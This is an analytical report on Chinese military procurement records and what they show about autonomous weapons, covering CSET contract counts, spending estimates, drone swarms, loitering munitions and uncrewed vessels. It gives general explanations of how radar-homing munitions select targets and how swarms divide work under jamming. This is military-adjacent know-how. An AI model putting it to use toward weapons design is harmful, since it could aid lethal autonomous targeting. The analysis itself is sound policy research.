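# What Chinese military procurement records show about autonomous weapons

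## How can purchase notices show what the Chinese military is building?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, buys part of its equipment in public. Its units post notices online that describe what they want, invite companies to bid and later name the winner. The goods range from toilet seats to complete combat drones. Researchers outside China collect these notices in bulk, above all at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They use them to study the PLA's adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), about which it otherwise discloses little. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the aim as working out what China will do before it does it.

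A central question in all this work is whether China is buying weapons that can attack without a human decision. These are usually called lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States dispute the exact definition, and China has a very narrow one.

The purchases are part of a larger programme that the PLA calls intelligentization. Chinese planners divide military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplied modern vehicles and platforms, informatization added networks and data, and intelligentization builds on AI. The term intelligentization first appeared in China's 2015 defence white paper, and it remains official policy. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system", according to *Xi Focus*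 (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The PLA also maintains that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026) suspects it may no longer be able to keep that promise, in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

### One attack, step by step

The easiest way to understand autonomy is to follow a single attack. Suppose a drone is hunting for an enemy warship off a coast. A person or a machine must first find an object on the water with radar or a camera. The next steps are to identify the object, since it may be a ferry, track it as it moves, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the damage. That assessment may start the sequence again.

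Machines have done parts of this for decades. Radars track aircraft, and missiles steer themselves towards a target that a person has picked. AI mostly adds to the identification step, through automated target recognition software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data.

Human control over a drone's decision to attack can vary. With a human in the loop, the drone sends its picture to an operator and holds fire until the operator approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. Or the operator may choose only the stretch of sea and the moment of launch, and leave the software to find, select and strike a ship.

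These arrangements are hard to tell apart in practice. An operator who has three seconds to approve each target is formally in the loop but may contribute very little. A supervisor on the loop needs a radio link to stop the drone, and the enemy may jam it, so the designers must decide beforehand whether the drone then turns for home or carries on. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the CSET study that set the pattern for later work on the notices, suggests that the PLA may compensate for weak spots in its own networks by putting AI on the platform itself, where it can run with partial or full autonomy.

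The same target recognition software can be used whether or not a person must approve the shot. That requirement may depend on a software setting or a standing order to the crew, and the military doesn't need to purchase a standing order. A purchase notice can therefore show that the PLA wants a machine able to find, identify or track a ship, but it will seldom show who decides to sink it. Fedasiuk and colleagues make the same distinction, treating target recognition as an integral step between detecting a target and engaging it, but not as an autonomous weapon in itself.

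### What each kind of notice proves

The first notice in a purchase is often a requirement, in which a unit describes a gap it wants filled. A requirement does not show that a product exists or that the unit will pay for one.

A request for proposal goes further, because the buyer describes the product and invites bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, applies the term to open tenders, requests for quotations, and even bare disclosures that a unit intends to buy something. All of these show demand, which may go unmet. CSET's *Examining Key Tech Areas in Government Contracts Data* notes that in the United States, a request for information may never lead to a contract. WireScreen's *Red line*, a company report on how the PLA obtains advanced American chips, documents failed tenders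 and supplier shortages in China.

A contract award is stronger evidence because the buyer has chosen a supplier, either through competitive bidding or by going directly to a single vendor. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Each listed the product and the winner, and about three-quarters listed the price. An award shows that the PLA made a purchase, but not that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that any unit took it into service. The buyer may also still modify or annul the contract. Fedasiuk and colleagues cautiously describe awards as representing things the PLA sought and "ostensibly received".

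Although the PLA is secretive, it seems to publish purchase notices mainly to find new suppliers. When it opened a website for weapons procurement, IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported that one purpose was to help private companies into the defence market. Probasco and colleagues also think this is why many requests are surprisingly frank, since a company that has never worked for the military cannot bid on something it cannot understand. Notices meant to find suppliers are worth taking seriously, because a military that spends limited money on a product presumably thinks it useful, which is more than one can infer from a speech. But the search for new suppliers also skews the sample towards things that a commercial firm can supply fairly cheaply. Probasco and colleagues identified no requests for a major weapons system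 among their 9,000.

### How CSET counted 343 contracts

*Harnessed Lightning* is based on 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards for equipment, including software and electronic components, and 18,354 of the awards were public. A public notice includes details such as the buyer, the product and the winning company. The remaining awards, roughly one in eight, were marked confidential or secret.

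Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the names of the public awards for 14 keywords. Most were Chinese words, such as those for "intelligent", "unmanned", "autonomous", "algorithm" and "learning", but one was the English abbreviation "AI". The search returned 523 contracts, many of them unrelated to AI. For example, "learning" matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" matched factory machinery. The researchers read the names and descriptions, removed 180 contracts and kept 343.

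Their criteria for including a contract were broad. They kept contracts for off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution, but excluded those for wing parts, moulds for making drones and "intelligent welding systems". A contract among the 343 may therefore be for a drone that a pilot flies entirely by remote control, so the total is not a count of autonomous weapons, or even of autonomous machines.

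The researchers then sorted the 343 contracts into seven areas of use, from vehicles to target recognition. This step was even less certain than the one before. As a check, they had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the contracts too, and its labels matched theirs in only half the cases. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements, changed some of the labels and ran the tool again, which raised agreement to 62 percent. For the remaining disagreements, the researchers kept their own labels. I expect another careful team would reach a similar total but noticeably different shares for each area.

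### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The study turns its count into money in two steps:

343 ÷ 18,354 ≈ 1.9 percent of public awards

1.9 percent × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion a year

The $86 billion is an estimate of what the PLA spends on equipment. The last breakdown China published was for 2017, when equipment made up about 41 percent of the defence budget. Fedasiuk and colleagues apply that share to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion.

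The prices in the notices add up to far less than the published estimate. Of the 343 contracts, 205 state a value, and these total about $49 million, an average of $240,000. The cheapest, at $1,300, was for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm, and the most expensive, at $3 million, was for a platform for managing drone data. If the other 138 contracts cost as much on average, all 343 would be worth about $82 million over eight months, or about $123 million a year, one-thirteenth of the published estimate.

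The gap comes from assuming that a share of contracts equals a share of money, which need not be true. If a navy signed one contract for a $1 billion warship and 99 for software at $240,000 each, software would make up 99 percent of its contracts but only a little over 2 percent of its spending. A direct test would divide the value of the AI contracts by the value of all 18,354 public awards, but the estimate uses only the number of contracts.

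The $1.6 billion figure is probably too high. The AI contracts are small, while an equipment budget covers ships, aircraft and missiles. The broad definition of AI inflates the 1.9 percent. Most of the public awards came from state-owned arms companies and research institutes rather than the PLA's service branches, and the price of a component that an arms company buys may be counted again in the price of the finished weapon.

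Other factors could make the estimate too low. Secret programmes are probably the most expensive, and much of the money for a young technology goes into research and development instead of finished products. A contract for a fighter aircraft with AI software would not turn up in a search for "intelligent" or "algorithm" unless the contract's name contained such a word. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. Fedasiuk notes in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* that more than 5 percent of the main service branches' public contracts were AI-related. Using 5 percent instead of 1.9 percent in the same calculation gives $4.3 billion.

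Fedasiuk and colleagues present their figure as a minimum because it leaves out secret programmes and research money. But other errors push the figure up, so actual spending could be lower. The only firm minimum is the $49 million in stated prices. Fedasiuk sums up the finding as spending in the low billions of dollars, which is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. The study's conclusion that China and the United States spend about the same on military AI depends on that guess.

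Newer data suggest that public notices still capture mostly small purchases. McFaul and colleagues found prices for 2,090 of their awards from 2023 and 2024, totaling $535.5 million. That is about $268 million a year, and about $256,000 per contract, which is close to the 2020 average. The higher annual total is weak evidence of growth because the two studies define and collect AI contracts differently.

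### What the notices leave out

A finished weapon that chooses its own targets is the sort of project a military would keep out of public tenders, so its absence from the notices is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The notices are more likely to include its parts, such as a recognition algorithm that a unit orders from a university. WireScreen also describes buyers who disguise their purchases of restricted chips by using shell companies and commercial intermediaries.

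Purchase notices are also hard to interpret because Chinese defence engineers often use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, although an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground controlling every turn. The word "intelligent" is even less precise. Nearly all the vehicle contracts in the 2020 sample use it, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell what made the vehicles intelligent or whether they used machine learning. Because the notices contain little technical detail, the researchers sometimes had to consult the manufacturers' advertisements, which are not neutral evidence of what a product can do.

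CSET posted the raw contract data behind *Harnessed Lightning* online, so others can repeat the count. The requests from 2023 and 2024 are much harder to check. Probasco and colleagues report that the documents are no longer accessible online, and they leave out references to individual notices, partly because the material is sensitive. Readers have to trust their quotations and translations, or write to them. *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) describes new Chinese restrictions on online information about the PLA, which ten military and state bodies drafted together. The restrictions are not specifically about procurement notices, but researchers who want next year's notices would be wise to save them the day they appear.

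## What autonomous systems has the PLA asked for and bought?

The best count of what the PLA buys comes from Fedasiuk and colleagues, who sorted 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 by use. More than a third of the contracts concern vehicles, while only 14 concern target recognition, the use closest to a decision to attack.

| Use | Contracts | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | Drones, swarm software, underwater vehicles |
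| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | Satellite image analysis, seabed mapping |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Fault prediction, "intelligent" packaging for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Jamming drones, monitoring of online opinion |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | Simulation of cruise missiles and drones |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | Decision model for battalions and companies |
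| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Detection of targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Processor card for AI software |

Most of the 121 vehicle contracts concern aircraft, but the researchers also put munitions research in this category, including a project on algorithms that estimate how deep a projectile penetrates.

Fedasiuk and colleagues write in their conclusion that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. Their own counts, which are a safer guide, contradict this. They found 29 such contracts, fewer than a quarter of the number for vehicles. Adding every intelligence and surveillance contract brings the total to only 92, still fewer than for vehicles.

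The PLA's five service branches awarded 188 of the 343 contracts. The largest single buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites, whose institutes and subsidiaries awarded 82. The air force awarded only ten, but it published just 199 contracts of any kind. Its share was therefore 5 percent, slightly above the navy's 4.6 percent. Fedasiuk and colleagues infer that the air force is much less interested in AI than the army or the navy, but the low number may only reflect how little the air force publishes.

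### Swarms, jammers and underwater vehicles

Several of the 2020 contracts concern drone swarms. PLA units and CASC institutes ordered clusters of air-launched drones and the parts a swarm needs, including radios that network automatically, software that manages each drone as a member of the group, and sensors that prevent collisions. Such equipment lets a few operators handle many drones, and it would be just as useful for a swarm that only takes pictures.

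In October 2020, the army ordered "drone swarm targets" for about $900,000. Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell from the contract how the army meant to use them. This is presumably the same order they list elsewhere as the army's most expensive AI contract, under which a CASC subsidiary was to develop a drone swarm for $890,000. Armies fly drones as targets for air-defence crews, so the swarm may have been meant for practice against swarm attacks, but the contract's name could also describe a swarm meant to attack.

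The army also paid $160,000 for a "microwave reconnaissance jamming drone" and ordered "electromagnetic weapon" payloads for small drones. These are closer to weapons than most of the purchases. But jammers disrupt radios and radars rather than kill people, so even a jamming drone that chose its own targets would not be a lethal autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

Five contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and a sixth was for a system to integrate a ship's "intelligent" functions. One of the buyers, the Strategic Support Force (then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare), ordered its vehicles from Tianhe Defense, which advertises a model that can dive below 200 metres on its own. The publicly purchased vehicles are mostly small or medium-sized and used mainly for surveillance. Autonomy is also less remarkable underwater than in the air, because radio waves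 hardly travel through seawater and a vehicle without a cable has to navigate by itself whether or not it carries a weapon.

Many of the other vehicle purchases are mundane. The army ordered a self-driving tanker truck. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, paid nearly $400,000 for a tethered drone, a type useful for maintaining communications in an emergency. The navy's most expensive AI contract, at $1.3 million, was for fitting drones with multi-purpose pods.

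### From target recognition to autonomous weapons

The 14 target recognition contracts are important despite their small number because Fedasiuk and colleagues base their main argument about autonomous weapons on this kind of work. One contract was for a recognition algorithm and software for uncrewed surface boats. Two others, one for automatically detecting targets at sea and one for a database of typical marine targets with a recognition module, were to use deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from large sets of examples. The buyers included a state shipbuilding company and the navy's aviation university, which placed orders with two civilian universities. Many of the suppliers were still at an early stage with the technology, so the PLA was in effect paying for research.

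It is often hard to tell whether a drone purchase includes such software. Shandong Hie-Tech, a private company, advertises drone software that locks on to a vehicle and finds it again after it passes behind cover. In June 2020, the company won a navy contract for "UAVs [drones] and supporting equipment". The navy may or may not have bought the software with the aircraft.

Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that find and attack people autonomously. They reason that such a weapon must recognize a target and then control its fire, and that the PLA and its suppliers are working on both capabilities. They add that China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that it could build a good deal without breaking its own rule.

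They support this with evidence from outside the contracts. Computer vision is by far the most active field in the PLA's published AI research, and the share of papers on military target recognition grows every year. Some of the work is clearly meant for weapons. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that deep learning could help ship-launched missiles hit targets more accurately. The Paper, a state-run news outlet, described giving missiles a "super-powerful brain" as the lifelong pursuit of a laboratory at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

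The target recognition purchases that Fedasiuk and colleagues describe are for detecting and classifying objects, and none is for fire control. The fire control part of the argument is based on research papers and media reports.

There is a bigger problem with reading intentions from these purchases, since the software is just as useful to a military that keeps a person approving every shot. How far a purchase should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is under one plan than under the other:

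odds after = odds before × (chance of the purchase if the PLA plans autonomous weapons ÷ chance of the purchase if it plans to keep human approval)

If, for illustration, the first chance is 95 percent and the second is 90 percent, the ratio is about 1.06, and someone who started at 50 percent would move to about 51 percent. The exact figures don't matter much as long as both chances are high, and it is hard to see why either would be low.

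Target recognition is also an old technology. In its simplest form, it compares a target's signature with a library of stored signatures. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey, which found that most modern systems still use pre-programmed rules like those used since the 1970s, without machine learning. Many countries own such systems, and owning them has not reliably indicated that a country is about to remove people from the decision to attack.

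The 15 command and control contracts are weak evidence to the contrary. The few that give enough detail to judge seem to be for systems that support human decisions rather than replace them. For example, the army ordered a decision-making model for battalions and companies, and software for teams of people and machines. But the most important command systems are probably secret, so these contracts should not reassure anyone very much.

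The purchases are better evidence of the PLA's ability than of its intentions. A military needs reliable recognition software to build a weapon that chooses its own targets well, and one that has the software could later remove the human approval step. In 2021, that ability was still limited. Recent Chinese papers reported accuracy above 80 percent, but many of the algorithms were trained to recognize stationary objects in images taken from far overhead, which is easier than recognizing moving targets that hide.

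So the cautious conclusion that China may yet build such weapons is justified. Fedasiuk and colleagues go further, saying that the university laboratory and the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a state research institute, appear to be driving the development of lethal autonomous weapons in China. Their evidence shows target recognition research at both places, which is not the same as developing such weapons. A requirement that a drone complete its attack after losing radio contact would be much stronger evidence, but they describe no contract with that requirement.

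Research explicitly aimed at autonomous attack would also be stronger evidence. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a summary of an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous drone swarms for urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. This is direct evidence of interest, though the military may never order the weapons that researchers study.

### What the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024

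Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 PLA requests from a few years later. Most have fairly small budgets, and many set a deadline of only three to six months. Many also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. That seems right, because a few months might be enough to adapt a recognition program or connect a new radio to a drone, but hardly enough to develop a major weapon, and the researchers found no requests for one.

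According to Probasco and colleagues, most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concern damage assessment. These tasks come before and after the decision to attack. The published material includes little about the steps in between, which are needed to tell whether a person makes that decision. One request that comes close to those steps sought fast, reliable communications for "multi-domain support fire and reconnaissance", which would help pass target data from sensors to weapons.

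Some requests were for technology to make weapons better at recognizing targets. The PLA asked for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and for better torpedo homing. It also sought software to recognize camouflaged personnel, an unusual request because the targets are explicitly people. Software on board a missile runs after launch, when an operator may be unable to check its choice of target. But a person has usually picked the target beforehand, and better recognition makes the weapon more accurate without being evidence that the decision has been handed to software.

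Translation adds to the uncertainty, because the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object that a computer vision program is designed to detect. Probasco and colleagues raise this problem for requests about space, where "target detection" may mean only that the PLA wants to observe satellites. The same ambiguity could affect the 2020 contracts, since a database of "marine targets" might contain fishing boats and buoys as well as warships.

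The most striking request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Nobody could fly so many by hand, so the aircraft would have to do most of their own flying. It would also be hard for humans to approve attacks. If all 80 found a target within ten minutes, a single operator would have 7.5 seconds for each decision. But the published description does not specify the number of operators or whether the aircraft carry weapons. They might only carry cameras or relay radio signals.

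Other requests covered communications within swarms of different kinds of vehicles. One was for a control system that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and that can take feedback from people or software agents. The PLA also asked for robot dogs for surveillance, and for a base security system with more than 250 drones and more than 1,000 cameras.

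These examples are scattered because Probasco and colleagues largely left requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later research, including them only when a vehicle had a specific task such as reconnaissance or relaying communications. Their analysis of the largest later sample therefore mostly omits what was the largest category of contracts in 2020. CSET's next publication from the same records, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), deals with computer chips, and as of September 2026 CSET's *Reports* page showed no study of the vehicles among its recent publications. Probasco and colleagues also chose not to count requests by type, since many were vague or covered several tasks, so the two samples can't be compared to measure growth.

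### Cheap drones, robot dogs and patents

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article by three members of the same CSET team, reports that the PLA is developing swarms of drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. It also reports that the PLA is requesting large quantities of small, cheap drones for future wars, much as the Pentagon planned to do in its Replicator programme. The PLA has asked manufacturers and researchers for robot dogs and humanoid robots too.

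The mention of large quantities suggests that the PLA wants more than prototypes. But the article gives no numbers, prices or dates for these requests, so it is hard to weigh them against the small experimental projects that dominate the CSET sample. It also leaves open whether a swarm that coordinates attacks would need a person to approve them.

Bresnick and colleagues add that their analysis shows the PLA "is delivering", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In the CSET study, published a month earlier, Probasco and colleagues had written that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a working product that the PLA adopted. Elsewhere in their article, Bresnick and colleagues are more careful. They note that China lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the radar signatures of foreign weapons, and that the war in Ukraine has shown how much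 harder it is to use autonomous drones in battle than to develop them.

The 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 that McFaul and colleagues collected should include some uncrewed systems, since CSET's definition of an AI-related notice covers autonomous vehicles, but the total is not a count of those systems. The study is mainly about suppliers, which CSET describes as a mix of traditional state-owned contractors and newer companies. In 2020, 166 of the 273 known suppliers were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. Companies that small are more likely to sell the PLA a component or a small drone than a complete weapon system.

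In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents showed attempts to enable drones to recognize and track targets and to fly in formation with little human intervention. That figure combines the two, so it is unclear how many were purchase requests. A patent does not show that anyone has ordered or built the invention, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed.

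One of the patent filings came from Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research. The filing describes using a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. The software would help make decisions about targets as well as recognize them. But those targets would mostly be uncrewed, so the swarm is a poor example of software that decides to kill people.

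Reuters also drew on an analysis by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, who examined several hundred PLA tenders issued over six months in 2025. Cheung found that notices related to DeepSeek became more frequent during the year and that more contractors claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek models but could not verify all the tenders in Cheung's analysis. These findings concern the software and chips that the PLA prefers, and using a language model for planning is very different from using one to control a weapon.

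In November 2024, the PLA sought AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives, the clearest request for an autonomous machine in the Reuters review. Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. The tasks in the tender do not include shooting, although state media have published pictures of armed robot dogs in Chinese military drills. The tender falls within the period that CSET studied, so it may be one of the robot dog requests that Probasco and colleagues mention rather than an additional one.

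## Which swarms, loitering munitions and uncrewed vessels has China shown or tested?

Most of what the PLA buys publicly is parts, software and small machines. Complete weapons appear at parades, at arms fairs and on state television, which provide different kinds of evidence. The table grades each system as displayed, tested, bought or in service, using the highest grade that the public evidence supports. A displayed weapon may be an empty shell. A tested weapon has worked at least once on camera, a bought one has a paying customer, and one in service belongs to regular units that train with it.

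| System | Class | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Swarm | Tested (shown March 2026) |
| National University of Defense Technology swarm | Swarm | Tested (shown January 2026) |
| Harpy | Loitering munition | Bought from Israel |
| ASN-301 or a close relative | Loitering munition | Tested by a regional command (October 2025) |
| Feilong-60A and FL-300C | Loitering munition | Displayed (2026) |
| HSU-001 | Underwater vehicle | Displayed (2019) |
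| Large vehicles in the September 2025 parade | Underwater vehicle | Displayed |
| Small surveillance vehicles | Underwater vehicle | Bought (2020) |
| Sharp Shark-10 | Surface boat | Displayed as a concept (2026) |

### Drone swarms

On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed the first full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Atlas consists of a launch truck, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The truck carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The drones can carry cameras, jammers or explosives. The crew chooses the launch order and might, for example, send scouts first, then jammers, then attack drones.

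The testers placed three similar-looking targets on a range for the demonstration. According to CCTV, the system scouted them, identified the command vehicle among them by itself, opened the launcher and sent out drones, which locked on in flight and hit the vehicle. After the identification, an engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." CCTV does not mention an assessment of the damage.

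The broadcast also does not make clear whether a person or software ordered the strike. It shows an operator at work, and the target was identified before the launch, so a person had time to approve it. But the footage would have looked much the same if software had gone straight from identification to launch.

Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational* considers the film more meaningful than an exhibition stand because it shows the whole sequence of an attack. That is fair, but the film shows only one attack, on a prepared range. A random choice among the three targets would have been right a third of the time. Viewers also cannot know how many attempts came before the one on film.

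CCTV says one operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch trucks. EurAsian Times (2026) gives the same limit for a single command vehicle, which could presumably seat several people. Either way, the number is less impressive than it sounds, because in 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues found a commercial network gateway, SwarmLink, whose seller advertised support for more than 300 vehicles. One person can also send 96 drones at one approved target without making a separate decision for each drone.

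Getting the drones to divide up the work is harder. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a radar and 5 km from a truck, while drone B is 3 km from the radar and 9 km from the truck. If A takes the nearer target, B has to fly to the truck, and they cover 11 km in total. If they swap targets, they cover only 8 km. Drones can find the better split by exchanging estimates of how far each would have to fly to each target, much like bidders in an auction. CCTV says only that the drones share information and adjust their positions, so Atlas may use another method. Any method of this kind needs working links between the drones, which an enemy will try to jam.

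CETC's engineers claimed on state television that "even with zero signal" the drones can complete the mission together, according to Hosford (2026) in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*. If that means no signal from the operator, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the link is lost, and the drones must either hit a target that a person chose earlier or choose one themselves. If it means no signal between the drones either, they have to follow a prior plan or watch each other with cameras. Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar ones. But those claims are also advertising, so they are weak support, and footage of a strike under jamming would be far better evidence.

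The PLA has its own swarm project at the National University of Defense Technology. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), who follow the PLA for the Asia Society, report that CCTV disclosed a test there on 20 January 2026 and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) adds that these were fixed-wing aircraft launched from several vehicles at once, after training in simulators and real flights. Some scouted, some jammed or acted as decoys, and others attacked. The drones could also switch roles, and a researcher, Xiang Xiaojia, said they divided the work by "autonomous negotiation".

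Xiang also said that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that the drones could still plan their own routes and search an area together. This claim is more specific and more modest than CETC's, since searching is only the first step of an attack. Xiang did not say that the drones struck anything during the interference.

Shephard's *China aims UAVs at markets home and abroad* describes an earlier Chinese test of launching drones in bulk from a truck, in which a CETC subsidiary used 48 small drones carried on a six-wheeled vehicle. The newer work is mostly on how the drones behave after launch, and some of it is modelled on animals. CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026) points to a Wall Street Journal article on this research. Flocks are a natural model because they need no leader. If each bird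 keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, the whole flock can turn together and carry on after losing some members.

The public contracts don't show whether the PLA has bought Atlas. McFaul and colleagues list CETC among the state-owned companies that won the most AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, but CETC also makes radars, radios and much else.

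### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area, then dives into a target, destroying both itself and the target. Some types send video to an operator, who picks the target. The ASN-301, made by the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, homes in on radar signals instead. Fedasiuk and colleagues call it a reverse-engineered copy of Israel's Harpy. Briefly's *China showed off how it fires Shahed-like drones* reports that China had bought 100 Harpys.

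A weapon of this type works roughly as follows. Before launch, the crew enters a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone flies there by satellite and inertial navigation, then circles while its receiver searches for those signals. When the receiver picks up a match, the drone turns towards the source and dives. Nobody approves the attack on that particular radar, which may not have been switched on when the drone took off.

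The ASN-301 therefore selects its own target in the ordinary sense of the words, and it needs only a filter for radio signals, not AI, to do so. The crew decides which signals and which area to attack, and one could argue that this is the real choice of target. This is one reason why states cannot agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. However, the crew's information is soon out of date. Army Recognition's *China Tests ASN-301 Anti-Radar Drone Raising New Threats* gives the drone a range of 288 km, a top speed of 220 km/h and a loitering time of almost four hours. Even at top speed and without loitering, it would take about 80 minutes to reach a target at its full range.

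The same article reports that the seeker picks up radars between 2 and 16 gigahertz from as far as 25 km away. Civilian ships carry navigation radars at about 3 and 9 gigahertz, so the software has to compare signal features besides frequency to tell a warship from a freighter. Some versions may have a data link that would let the crew call off an attack, but Army Recognition is unsure of this.

On 27 October 2025, CCTV showed the Eastern Theater Command, the regional command opposite Taiwan, firing a loitering munition from a truck with six launch tubes. Army Recognition takes this as confirmation that the ASN-301 is in front-line service. CCTV didn't name the weapon, however, and Mandal, in the Janes article *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise*, suggests more cautiously that it may be an updated ASN-301 that could enter service soon. The weapon therefore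 seems best graded as tested and probably close to service.

The film is also weak evidence that the radar seeker works. According to Briefly, the drone dived into what seemed to be a mock airfield with a shelter nearby. It may have homed on a transmitter there or flown to coordinates the crew had entered.

Public tenders also include loitering munitions. Meta-Defense's *The Chinese People's Liberation Army will equip itself with suicide drones* (2020) reported in March 2020 that the PLA was seeking two models, and The National Interest's *Watch Out* (2021) says that the announcement appeared on a military procurement website. This is an exception, since the PLA usually keeps finished weapons out of public notices. The announcement shows only that the PLA wanted the munitions, and the CSET count for 2020 could easily have missed a later award if its name contained none of the 14 search words.

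At the time, Chinese industry offered at least two candidates. DefenseMirror's *China to Buy 2 Types of Loitering Munitions* lists the CH-901, which weighs 9 kg and can fly for two hours within 15 km of its launcher, and the WS-43, which has a range of 60 km and a 20 kg warhead. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training and modernization command, expects that in a war over Taiwan the PLA could use large drones to find radars and artillery and then pass the targets to truck-launched CH-901s. Because the drones would find the targets, a person could approve each one before the munition takes off. The CH-901's 15 km radius is too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so the PLA would have to land the trucks first or launch from ships close to Taiwan's coast. The ASN-301 could cross from the mainland.

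Newer models have appeared at arms fairs. In April 2026, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed the Feilong-60A in Malaysia. The weapon is launched from an ordinary rocket artillery vehicle, and Roukoz (2026), in *DSA 2026*, calls it semi-autonomous. Norinco also exhibited the FL-300C early in 2026, according to the Asia Society. Exhibits like these are aimed at foreign customers, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA wants.

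There is no solid evidence that China has placed a bulk order for kamikaze drones. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* attributes the widely circulated figure of almost a million drones to one representative of an arms company, Poly Technologies, who gave no details of the type. The representative was explaining why the factory was too busy for other customers, so the claim is not good evidence of the order's size.

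### Uncrewed vessels

China first showed the HSU-001, a large underwater vehicle, at its National Day parade in 2019. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that Harbin Engineering University is the suspected developer. The university has built a series of smaller vehicles called Smart Water, which recognize targets and plan their own routes, and in 2020 several PLA units and state-owned companies gave it contracts for underwater target recognition. Observers cannot tell from a parade whether the HSU-001 carries the university's target-recognition software or any weapon. The same is true of the large underwater vehicles in the September 2025 parade in Beijing.

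Since radio is nearly useless under water, a submerged vehicle must communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second but carries very little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a plausible rate over several kilometres, a 100-kilobyte picture would take more than 13 minutes to send. A ship moving at 20 knots would cover about 8 km in that time. The transmission could also reveal the vehicle's position.

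An armed vehicle would therefore have three options when it found a ship. It could surface and radio for approval, which takes time and makes it easier to detect. It could attack only a target that a person had approved before the vehicle left port, but ships move, so that information would soon be out of date. Or it could attack without a person's approval. Many naval mines have long worked this way, going off when they sense a passing ship, and a mobile vehicle would do the same over a much larger area.

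The vehicles that the PLA is known to buy are for more modest tasks. One model advertised on a military drone marketplace, the ZF-01, dives to 100 metres and tows a string of underwater microphones. PLA research institutes also ordered automatic test equipment for vehicles that a repair crew can't easily reach. A vehicle that spends weeks alone at sea needs to diagnose its own faults, which doesn't involve choosing targets. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, none of the ten companies that sold the most autonomous underwater vehicles internationally as of 2021 were Chinese.

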